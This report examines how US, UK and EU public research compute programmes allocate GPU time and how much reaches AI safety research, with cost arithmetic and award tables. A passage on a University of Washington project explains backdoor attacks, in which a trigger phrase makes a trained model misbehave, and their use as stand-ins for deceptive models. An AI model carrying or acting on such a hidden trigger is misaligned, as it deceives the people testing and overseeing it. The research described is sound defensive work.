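# Public research compute programmes and AI safety research: what the US, UK and EU programmes provide

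## How free computer time works as a subsidy

Public research compute programmes are government schemes that give researchers free time on large computers for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means processing power. The United States has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, the United Kingdom has an AI Research Resource, and the European Union funds AI Factories around its shared supercomputers. The machines serve science and industry broadly, including drug discovery and start-ups testing products. Some users work on AI safety, and safety is a stated aim of both the US and UK programmes.

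Free computer time is an in-kind subsidy, meaning public support that arrives as a service instead of money. Its value is what the user would otherwise have paid. This description is consistent with British law, since the Subsidy Control Act 2022 governs access to the national machines, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). How much the subsidy helps safety research depends on what the researchers lack, how much time they win and what they can run with it.

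### Why safety researchers run short

Much safety research is experimental. A team might train a small model with a deliberate flaw and check whether a detection method finds it, record a large model's internal activity while it answers questions, or try many thousands of times to get a model to misbehave. These experiments need specialised chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), which are commonly compared against Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022.

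The big technology companies own far more of these chips than the public programmes do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first machines in the American pilot equalled about 5,000 H100s, and cited assessments that Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000. The task force that planned the American programme called this an "access divide" and warned that it narrows the range of people and ideas in the field. CSET added that the programme's purposes include research that companies may neglect. That argument applies to only part of safety research, because the leading developers have their own safety teams and chips. It is strongest for work that should not depend on a developer's goodwill, such as outside evaluation of its models, and for basic research that is not aimed at a product.

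Universities share supercomputers, but these fill up. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described the country's public systems as routinely oversubscribed, so that researchers went elsewhere or scaled down their plans. Renting has obstacles besides the price. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that cloud companies had no on-demand GPUs of any type left to rent in early 2026. Customers can sign longer contracts instead, but the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives 25% as the typical prepayment on terms of three months or more, which is awkward for a small non-profit funded one grant at a time.

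### From a public budget to a user's account

A government first needs machines. It can buy them, use time on computers it already funds, as the American pilot did for many of its machines, or rent capacity from cloud companies. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the price of the UK's most powerful public AI machine, at the University of Bristol, at more than £200 million for the hardware and its data centre, and more than £300 million with five to six years of electricity and support staff. For the UK, DSIT plans to combine publicly built supercomputers for training with cloud capacity for sudden peaks in demand and for running finished models.

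The programme then opens access routes, which are calls for applications that either stay open or have a deadline. Each route has its own rules on who may apply and for how much time. Applicants describe their project and the time it needs, and reviewers judge the plan against the call's criteria. Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computer time, usually with an end date and no money. Among the UK routes in the OECD's list, the smallest allows up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months and the largest up to 150,000 over six. A government can also reserve capacity for a named body without a competition, as DSIT has promised to do for the UK's AI Security Institute.

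On the machine, jobs usually wait in a queue until enough chips are free. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted Isambard-AI to feel familiar to people who had only used commercial clouds, so they planned for users to log in through a web portal with their university account and work in a browser notebook. They designed it to meet demand ranging from one chip for an hour to thousands of chips for months.

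### GPU-hours, FLOP and precision

A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A job that occupies 100 chips for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU-hours. Chips differ in speed, so the same number of GPU-hours can mean different amounts of work on two machines.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and one exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second.

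Chips calculate faster at lower numerical precision, which means using fewer bits to store each number, but the numbers are then coarser. Isambard-AI, with its 5,448 chips, reaches about 0.25 exaFLOPS at 64 bits, the usual standard for physics simulations, and more than 21 exaFLOPS at 8 bits. Government announcements give the 8-bit figure, under the name "AI exaFLOPS".

For training it is too generous by a factor of about four. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give the speed of each chip as roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, at which the chip runs half as fast. The 8-bit figure also relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications when two out of every four weights in the model are zero. Ordinary training has no such pattern of zeros, and without it the speed halves again. That leaves about 0.99 × 10^15 operations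 a second per chip, and 5.4 exaFLOPS for the whole machine. (Some developers now do part of their training arithmetic in 8 bits, which would put the useful peak somewhere between 5.4 and 10.8.)

The correction matters when comparing countries. CSET put the combined speed of the first American pilot machines at 3.77 exaFLOPS, measured at 16 bits and without sparsity wherever it had the data. On the same basis, Isambard-AI is about 1.4 times as fast as all of them together. Using its advertised 21 exaFLOPS would make it look more than five times as fast.

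### How much training an allocation buys

A rule of thumb gives the compute that a training run needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

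The other half of the sum is what an allocation supplies. No chip runs at its peak for a whole job, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Well-tuned training runs reach something like 40% of the 16-bit peak, which for an H100-class chip is about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

FLOP delivered ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 1.4 × 10^18 per GPU-hour

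CSET used the same method for the American pilot but assumed full utilisation, which it noted is uncommon. Its totals are therefore two and a half times what they would be at 40% utilisation.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text, takes far less. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning a model ten times larger on 100 million tokens takes only about 29 GPU-hours. Even if a badly tuned job wasted nine-tenths of its time, it would use a small fraction of the smallest UK award. Safety experiments span this whole range, so the amount of compute they need depends on the experiment.

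FLOP also don't measure memory, a limit CSET acknowledged in its own estimates. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least two chips to run at that precision and many more to train.

### What the time is worth

An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would be very large for an open call. It would be more than nine times the most that the largest UK route in the OECD's list allows, and would equal the use of every chip in Isambard-AI for almost eleven days. Its value in money depends on the rental price of a comparable chip. The H100 price is a fair guide because the GPU in Isambard-AI is an H100 joined to an Nvidia processor.

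In late November 2026 that price was about $3.11 an hour on an index by the data firm Silicon Data, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language report in Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) that relays Yahoo Finance. At that price, the award would be worth about $4.35 million.

| Award (GPU-hours) | FLOP at 40% utilisation | A training run of that size | Rental value at $3.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
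| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 7 billion parameters, 340 billion tokens | $31,000 |
| 150,000 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 7 billion parameters, 5.1 trillion tokens | $467,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 70 billion parameters, 4.8 trillion tokens | $4.35 million |

The estimated value of the big award depends on the hourly price used. At $2.82 an hour, the price in SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives large clouds more weight than small ones, the award is worth $3.9 million. A customer who signed a one-year contract in March 2026 paid about $2.35 an hour, or $3.3 million for the same time. At the top end, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of capacity at $5.97 an hour, which would value the award at $8.4 million. Roughly $4 million is a reasonable middle figure, but it could be off by a factor of two.

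It will also date quickly. Silicon Data's index had risen by nearly 60% in a year, which implies a price of less than $2 in November 2025. SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $2.80 that month, so the two firms' figures differ more for November 2025 than for the present. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, by contrast, describes a surplus.

The state pays less than the market price for a GPU-hour, so the time can be worth more to a researcher than it costs the public. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran continuously for five to six years, the machine's £300 million cost would come to between £1.05 and £1.26 per GPU-hour. Realistic idle time would raise that somewhat.

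A safety group with $4.35 million in cash would probably hire people as well as rent chips. Free computer time is worth less than its market price to such a group, because the group can't spend it on salaries. But when cloud companies have no capacity left to rent, the computer time may be worth more than the money.

The rental price of computer time leaves out most of the other things an experiment needs. Someone has to write the code, prepare the data and find out why a job on 200 chips keeps crashing. Isambard-AI's processors use the Arm design, so software built for the more common x86 type also has to be rebuilt. An allocation normally doesn't cover salaries, but some programmes provide engineering help alongside the time. Isambard-AI's running costs include a support team, and DSIT plans national centres that will also offer datasets, software and training. A three-person non-profit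 might be unable to use its hours without that help. An allocation also doesn't give researchers access to models whose developers keep the weights private, so on a public machine they work with their own models or with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Safety research and trustworthy AI

Official documents rarely mention safety alone. CSET says the American pilot is aimed particularly at "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues name "AI safety and trustworthiness research" as a priority for the UK resource. These labels cover two overlapping bodies of work.

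Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, or on detecting when they do not. It includes alignment (giving a system the goals its designers meant it to have), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and robustness against misuse. The uses DSIT lists for the AI Security Institute's computer time are safety research: evaluating foundation models, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and analysing frontier risks. Trustworthy AI is broader and also covers privacy, fairness, transparency and reliability in particular applications. For example, a method for training on hospital records without exposing patients is trustworthy AI but not safety research, while a method for catching a language model that conceals what it is doing is both.

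Some projects are hard to classify because the same interpretability technique might be used to study deception in language models or errors in a tumour classifier, and a one-line project summary often does not show which. A count of "trustworthy AI" projects is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of safety projects.

### Four tests for a programme

Four questions separate a programme that supports safety research from one that merely mentions it.

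1. May safety projects apply? The subject is seldom the obstacle. Eligibility more often turns on the type of organisation and its location: the UK routes, for instance, require that the work take place in the UK and aim at benefits for the UK. An independent non-profit may fit neither a call for universities nor one for small companies.

2. Do the criteria favour them? A programme can permit safety work, name it as an aim, or reserve capacity for it, and only a reservation guarantees any time. Where a call merely permits safety work, a proposal on deceptive models competes with fusion and drug discovery, under criteria that may reward economic growth.

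3. How much time did they get? The number of projects is a poor measure, since one award can be a hundred times the size of another. GPU-hours are better, and best as a share of everything the programme handed out.

4. Is one award large enough for the experiment? A machine's total capacity does not answer this, because, as CSET pointed out about the American pilot, no single project will ever receive all of it. The relevant comparison is between the FLOP that one allocation delivers and the FLOP that the experiment needs, with a separate check that the model fits in memory.

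## The US National AI Research Resource pilot

The United States spent more than three years planning its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A 2020 law directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, and the White House science office to form a task force on the idea. The task force's final report, in January 2023, suggested starting with a pilot (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, NSF article). In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch one.

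NSF opened the pilot on 24 January 2024 as a two-year proof of concept. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) lists ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. NSF leads the programme, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy run a branch of it for research that needs extra privacy and security, such as work on health records.

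The pilot pools its partners' existing resources. NSF and the Department of Energy provide time on supercomputers, other agencies supply datasets and expertise, and companies donate cloud credits, software and access to models. Researchers apply through one web portal and name their first and second choices of machine. Staff from the participating computing centres review the proposals, and each machine has its own eligibility rules. A project can use resources from several partners at once. Bates describes a University of Michigan team that used Nvidia's and Microsoft's clouds and OpenAI's services to look for energy-storage materials.

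### What the companies gave

NSF publishes a list of what each partner committed during the pilot. The table shows the main AI and cloud companies.

| Company | Contribution | Models included | Set purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Yes | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in credits or ChatGPT accounts | Yes | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
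| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Yes | Climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits | Yes, including OpenAI's models | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | Yes, pre-trained models | None |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, of which $24 million is cloud computing | Software tools | None |
| Google | Licences and support for its notebook, competition and data services | None listed | None |
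| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Llama is open-weight | None |

Researchers use the donated access to OpenAI's models and Claude through an API, which lets their programs send text to the company's computers and receive the model's answer. They can test how a model behaves, for example by trying thousands of ways to make it give dangerous instructions. The API does not let them read the model's internal activity, so interpretability work on the pilot needs open-weight models such as Llama.

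OpenAI's $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and societal impacts is the only contribution of computing or model access on NSF's list designated for safety research. It makes up less than 2% of the contributions with a stated dollar value, which total about $57 million. Anthropic, which described itself at the launch as "an AI safety and research company", gave its model access to climate researchers. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported both restrictions on the day the pilot opened. Access may have widened since. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, lists OpenAI and Anthropic credits among the pilot's resources without mentioning either restriction.

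Some partners contributed resources other than computing that safety researchers can use. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered open-source tools, including some for defending models against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail).

### From a safety theme to one focus area in thirteen

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was the theme of the first call for proposals, which had a deadline of 1 March 2024. The NAIRR Pilot gave five examples of suitable research:

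- testing, evaluating and verifying AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks
- ensuring that models act in line with society's values and obey safety guarantees

The last example is close to what researchers call alignment, and most of the others include some safety research. Projects in healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and education could also apply, but only for secondary consideration.

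Reviewers judged proposals of up to three pages on six criteria:

1. fit with the theme
2. readiness, and the prospect of progress in the near term
3. whether the technical approach was feasible
4. need for the computing on offer
5. the team's experience with advanced computing and data management
6. the estimated computing and data requirements

The theme therefore gave safety proposals an advantage over proposals on other subjects, although the call set no weights for the criteria. The other five criteria were about whether the team could do the work and needed the machine. They favoured an established university lab with working code over a new safety group that had never used a supercomputer.

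Projects also had to finish within six months. That is long enough for many fine-tuning or red-teaming experiments if the code is ready, but short for a team that still has to build its methods. The pilot required all results to be "open and publishable", which could be awkward for some safety work because a team that finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards may not want to publish the details.

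The theme lasted for only one round. On 6 May 2024 NSF opened a standing call, to run until the pilot ended or its resources ran out. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the call on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's website, lists 13 focus areas. Eight, such as using AI for scientific discovery, cut across subjects, and five concern particular fields. One of the five is "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy"; the others are cancer and health, farming and power grids, manufacturing, and climate. Safety proposals still matched a named priority but no longer had an advantage over proposals in the other focus areas.

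Safety stopped being the main theme while Biden was still in office, so a change of president does not explain the shift. NSF had said at the launch that a "broader" call would follow in the spring. The first call offered only government-funded machines. The companies' contributions, including OpenAI's credits, became available to safety researchers with the standing call, in the same month that the theme changed.

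In other respects the standing call suited safety groups better. Awards lasted 12 months, and reviewers made decisions every month. The call was open to non-profits, universities, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. An independent American safety non-profit could therefore apply in its own right. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much computing a project could request, whereas the UK routes cap each award.

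By September 2025 the general rules set few requirements on subject matter. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) required that research have "an AI component" and that every user work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US. Users did not have to be US citizens unless a particular resource required it. The pilot has also added start-up projects, which let teams test their code before making a full application, and "deep partnerships", which offer closer collaboration with selected partners. According to UCR Research Computing, start-up projects last up to three months, and teams get a decision on their request in about two weeks.

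NSF has changed how it describes the programme's goals. An early NSF brochure included the aim to "advance public trust in AI". By July 2026, NSF's website gave the fourth of four goals as advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". The newer wording is closer to safety research because it includes interpretability, whereas the public could come to trust AI that is unsafe. But it is a goal for the whole programme and, unlike the theme of the first call, does not help determine who gets computing time.

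### Who won time

The first round supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on systems supported by the Department of Energy, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The projects included work on the safety and security of language models, privacy, and synthetic data. Others used satellite images to map permafrost damage, identified farm pests or built a model for aquatic science.

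So the round included projects outside safety despite its theme, perhaps because too few strong safety proposals came in or because reviewers gave the theme limited weight. Overall demand was high. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told a White House event that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively but that the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

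Bates counted more than 150 awards for research and education in the pilot's first year. By 20 March 2026 the pilot's front page gave a total of more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. In September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects.

The pilot publishes each award's title, abstract and resources but does not break these totals down by subject, so they do not show how many projects concern safety. The table below sorts fourteen research awards using descriptions from the winning institutions, NSF and the pilot's front page. An award counts as safety research if it mainly studies how AI models misbehave, how people can attack or misuse them, or how to detect or prevent such misbehaviour, attacks or misuse. It counts as trustworthy AI if it meets that test or if its description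 includes as an aim the reliability, privacy, fairness, transparency or safe operation of an AI system.

| Institution | Subject | Time, where given | Safety research | Trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Louisiana at Lafayette | Attacks on models that write code | | Yes | Yes |
| University of Washington | Backdoor attacks in large models | | Yes | Yes |
| University of Utah | Reliability of compressed language models | 20,000 hours | No | Yes |
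| Argonne National Laboratory | Training models without sharing sensitive data | | No | Yes |
| Florida International University | "Reliable and secure" AI to speed up simulations | | No | Yes |
| Stanford University | Robots guided by vision-language models | | No | Yes |
| New York University | Better vision models | 50,000 GPU-hours | Unclear | Unclear |
| Purdue University | Resilient learning across large networks | | No | Unclear |
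| Stanford University | Computer vision for monitoring patients | | No | No |
| University of Connecticut | Water on mountain slopes | | No | No |
| Virginia Tech | Water quality in lakes | | No | No |
| University of Washington | Interactions between proteins | 5,000 hours | No | No |
| University of Michigan | Materials for energy storage | | No | No |
| University of Illinois | Science videos for deaf learners | | No | No |

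Two of the 14 projects are clearly safety research and six are trustworthy AI. These counts can't be used to estimate either category's share of the whole programme, because universities choose which awards to publicise, NSF picks examples to show variety, and several of these projects come from the round that had safety as its theme. The counts also depend heavily on the definitions used. The Florida project, for instance, qualifies as trustworthy AI because of its title, but ALCF's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes the project's purpose as making scientific simulations faster.

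The Louisiana project, led by Xiali Hei with the postdoctoral researcher Md Imran Hossen, studies language models trained to write software. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette says the team plans to look for new vulnerabilities in these models, especially to code injection, in which an attacker gets harmful code into a program, and to develop a way to identify such threats. This security research bears directly on AI safety because programmers may run a model's code without checking every line.

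Jeff Bilmes at the University of Washington leads a project on backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. The model acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker intended. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. Safety researchers also use backdoored models as stand-ins for deceptive ones, since both behave well under testing and badly elsewhere.

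The Utah project is a borderline case of safety research. Compression makes a language model smaller and cheaper to run, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits, but it can damage what the model has learned. Bates says the team is checking whether compressed models remain accurate, reliable, robust and trustworthy. The results would matter for safety if compression also weakened a model's safeguards, but the project's stated aim is broader.

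The University of Utah says the project received 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reported 50,000 GPU-hours on the same machine. Delta's main AI chip is Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. If the hours were on A100s, Utah's award equals about 6,300 H100-hours and New York's about 15,800. At the late-2026 rental price of $3.11 an hour, they would be worth about $20,000 and $49,000. (Bates places the Utah work on DeltaAI, a newer machine with chips of the H100 class, which would roughly triple the value of its hours.)

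These awards are similar in size to the smallest in the UK and large enough for a lot of safety research. By arithmetic alone, Utah's hours on the older chips would cover about 200 runs that each fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, but not training a competitive language model from scratch. The announcements give no figure for either of the two clear safety projects, so the pilot's support for them is hard to value.

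### How much computing the pilot has

CSET calculated its figure of 3.77 exaFLOPS by adding the published speeds of the processors in six federally funded resources as of April 2024.

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity, compared with 4.5% from Frontera in Texas and 4% from Delta. Summit was open only to projects that needed at least a fifth of it, or about 5,500 of its 27,500 GPUs, so small experiments could not use it. CSET expected it to shut down in October 2024. The other five resources together supplied about 0.47 exaFLOPS, or roughly 600 H100s by CSET's conversion.

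The typical user in the first round did not have access to Summit. NCSA, which runs Delta, says most of the 27 projects on NSF-funded machines were assigned to Delta. Those teams shared part of Delta, whose total capacity was about 4% of the pilot's headline figure.

The time available to AI projects was also limited, because the machines served other sciences too. In an August 2024 update, CSET calculated that the pilot's allocations came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All the machines running at full speed, a combined 3.77 exaFLOPS, could do that much computation in less than ten days. CSET judged this enough to train one model like GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, both at least a year old by then, but too little for GPT-4.

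CSET's total could be too high or too low. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it falls to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. CSET also counted Frontera's more than 17,000 ordinary processors, which are inefficient for AI. But it left out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not assigned to a machine, one specialised AI system for which it had no 16-bit figure, and the companies' donations.

Voltage Park, a cloud company, has since donated one million H100 GPU-hours to the pilot, according to NSF. At 40% utilisation, these hours deliver about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than all the government time in CSET's calculation, yet they would cost only about $3.1 million to rent at late-2026 prices. They are open to science, engineering, health and climate projects as well as safety.

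Other additions are harder to measure. Nvidia's $24 million of cloud computing would buy about 7.7 million H100-hours at $3.11 each, but the number is probably lower if Nvidia valued the gift at list prices. Cerebras, which makes specialised AI chips, promised up to four exaFLOPS. That is more than CSET's total, but NSF does not list the numerical precision or how long projects can use the systems. Universities also contributed more machines through the standing call, including Anvil at Purdue and Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh.

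Bates says NSF expected a new facility at the Texas Advanced Computing Center to begin operating during 2026 with a supercomputer called Horizon, which would have 100 times Frontera's AI computing capability. If that comparison uses the same measure as CSET's, Horizon would reach about 17 exaFLOPS, more than four times the pilot's original capacity. Horizon will serve open science in general, so its speed does not indicate how much time NAIRR users will get.

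The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, which introduces an NSF-commissioned study, warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who depend on NSF's computing are both rising faster than public investment.

### The operations centre and regional hubs

NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals for a centre to run the programme, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego won the award. The centre will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years.

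That is $7 million a year for organisation and services. The centre depends on other funders and donors for its machines. It will coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply computing, build a single national portal, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. For a small safety group, help with software could be as valuable as extra computing hours.

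NSF says the centre will strengthen the country's capacity for AI research and "AI-enabled scientific discovery", and its announcement does not mention safety. Bruch repeats the NAIRR goal of advancing interpretability, security and trust, but none of the centre's listed tasks is specific to that goal. Ashley Atkins, the centre's deputy director, links its work to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

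On 4 August 2026, NSF announced the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million programme. The hubs will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies to give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing. NSF says the hubs are meant to support AI-enabled discovery across scientific disciplines and develop a workforce with the skills to use AI. It does not name safety as an aim. The operations centre will coordinate with the hubs, so safety researchers may be able to use some of their machines, but they would be one group of users among many.

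## The UK AI Research Resource: open calls and who wins time

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Each is operated by its university, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, handles applications for time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set the policy until 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over its role. Staff from UKRI and the department make the final decisions on awards.

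Isambard-AI went into full service in July 2025. Zenith replaced an older Cambridge machine, Dawn, in the programme on 15 October 2026, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, fewer than a fifth as many as in Isambard-AI. Public access on this scale is recent. In July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction and early users could use only about 400 of Dawn's chips, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

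UKRI's calls do not allocate all of Isambard-AI's time. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides by Williams and Alam from April 2024, shows separate shares for the AI Safety Institute (AISI's earlier name), the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, where the machine is located.

### Three tracks

In its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT criticised the way Britain had shared out public computer time. The process was slow and fragmented, and it put keeping the machines busy ahead of the results. The department promised three tracks instead:

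- general use, for short projects by universities, companies and public bodies, with a quick application
- mission-driven science, through timed calls in subjects such as engineering biology, nuclear fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology
- dedicated capacity for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund that backs British AI companies

Only the third track mentions safety, and AISI decides how to use its share. Other safety researchers have to compete in the first two tracks unless they work with AISI.

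The roadmap's principles include "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone may apply, but the department would rather give a lot of compute time to a few ambitious projects than a little to everyone. That could suit a safety group planning one large experiment, if reviewers count safety as a national priority.

### How safety figured in the rules

Safety had a clearer place in the early plans. Williams and Alam summarise DSIT's concept for access as it stood in April 2024, five months after the government hosted the AI Safety Summit. The concept covered researchers and doctoral training centres, with the inclusion of start-ups still to be decided. Its three examples of research were "AI safety and understanding", applied foundation models and large-scale AI. This was a proposal and set no quota, but a safety researcher who read it would have expected to be among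 the programme's main users.

The next call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), had other priorities. It invited short projects in fundamental AI research ("especially embodied AI", meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world), biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. An alignment project could have applied under fundamental research, and work on misuse perhaps under national security. A panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Only universities and public research bodies could apply, and they had one week, from 30 June to 7 July. Applicants also had to show that they already did frontier AI research on GPUs and that computing power, not expertise, was holding them back.

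In November 2025 the government opened the first call in the mission-driven track. The *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours for work in the five sciences named in the roadmap. It also accepted a sixth category, AI-driven research and scientific discovery, defined as new models and virtual systems for automating science. Charities and companies could apply this time. A study of how an automated scientist might mislead its users would have had a reasonable case for qualifying under the sixth category, but general alignment research would not.

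The general-use routes have looser requirements. The smallest, Gateway, provides 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. UKRI's example topics for it include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and can explain their decisions, which is safety research, and algorithms that detect bias and protect privacy, which falls under trustworthy AI. Applicants must explain how their project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions "or other relevant policy priorities". Safety researchers can use the last of these criteria, since the government has an institute for AI security.

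Successful Gateway applicants should be running jobs about a month after they apply. One member of staff reviews each application, and UKRI releases time every two weeks. First-time users have priority. A project that has used 90% of its time can ask once for another 50%.

Until January 2026 the next step up was the Innovator route, which offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI's guidance did not mention safety, but this was probably the most suitable open route so far for safety research. The guidance named charities and non-profits as eligible. Two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community assessed each proposal against five criteria, one of which included advancing the understanding of AI itself. UKRI expected applicants to have used a Gateway award first. If they had not, it held back most of the hours until they had proved that their code worked at scale, for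 example by using 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Open to | Place of safety in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch call, June 2025 | Not stated | Universities, public research bodies | Not named; could fit fundamental AI research |
| Gateway, rolling | 10,000 | Researchers in any sector | Robustness and responsible AI among the example topics |
| Rapid Access, rolling | Up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized organisations | Not named; for products before launch |
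| Innovator, closed January 2026 | 50,000–150,000 | Research bodies, companies, charities, non-profits | Not named; general AI research in scope |
| AI for Science, closed December 2025 | 200,000–1 million | Research bodies, charities, companies | Not named; science subjects only |
| Sovereign AI, first round closed | Up to 1 million | UK start-ups | "Trust & assurance" is one of six focus areas |
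| AI open access, closed July 2026 | 50,000–1.4 million | Research bodies, companies, others | Not named; could fit novel algorithms and tools |

There are also smaller routes for specific groups. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* promises dedicated time to holders of one fellowship scheme. The *Cloud access call*, which was open for a week in July 2026, offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in commercial cloud credits.

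As of late 2026, the government's *AI Research Resource* page gives guidance for only two application routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. Until another large call opens, a university safety group that missed the summer deadline can therefore get 10,000 GPU-hours, or 15,000 with the top-up.

### Trust and assurance at the Sovereign AI Unit

The Sovereign AI Unit opened its own competition for start-ups in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the computing time at around £20 million a year, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* capped each company at 1 million GPU-hours.

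"Trust & assurance" is one of the unit's six focus areas, alongside compute efficiency, next-generation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and dual-use systems. Assurance normally means checking that a system does what its maker promises, so a company selling tests or monitoring for AI agents would fit. Sovereign AI also applies four criteria, which are more demanding than the list of subjects: strategic relevance to the UK, technical quality and ambition, the need for large amounts of computing, and a "scaling pathway", which for a start-up presumably means a plan to grow. A safety company with customers could make that case, but a non-profit that publishes its methods for free could not, and the offer isn't meant for that kind of organisation.

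Judging by the fields reported in Computer Weekly, none of the first six companies to receive time worked mainly on safety. Their fields were biological foundation models, world simulation, infrastructure for running models, AI agents, engineering biology, and AI for national security, which could include some security research. The government also obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the six, a condition that university awards do not carry.

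The unit does pay for some safety work through contracts, which, unlike allocations, can cover salaries. It has up to £180 million for contracts with start-ups and small companies, and one of its first four challenges is "Enabling safe AI agent adoption". The unit wants methods that help an organisation's security chief decide whether an agent is safe enough to use, or that reduce an agent's risks through monitoring and controls.

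### The 2026 AI open access call

The *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026, offered the largest awards of any AIRR competition. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, for use over 6 or 12 months. Up to 8 million GPU-hours were available across the whole call.

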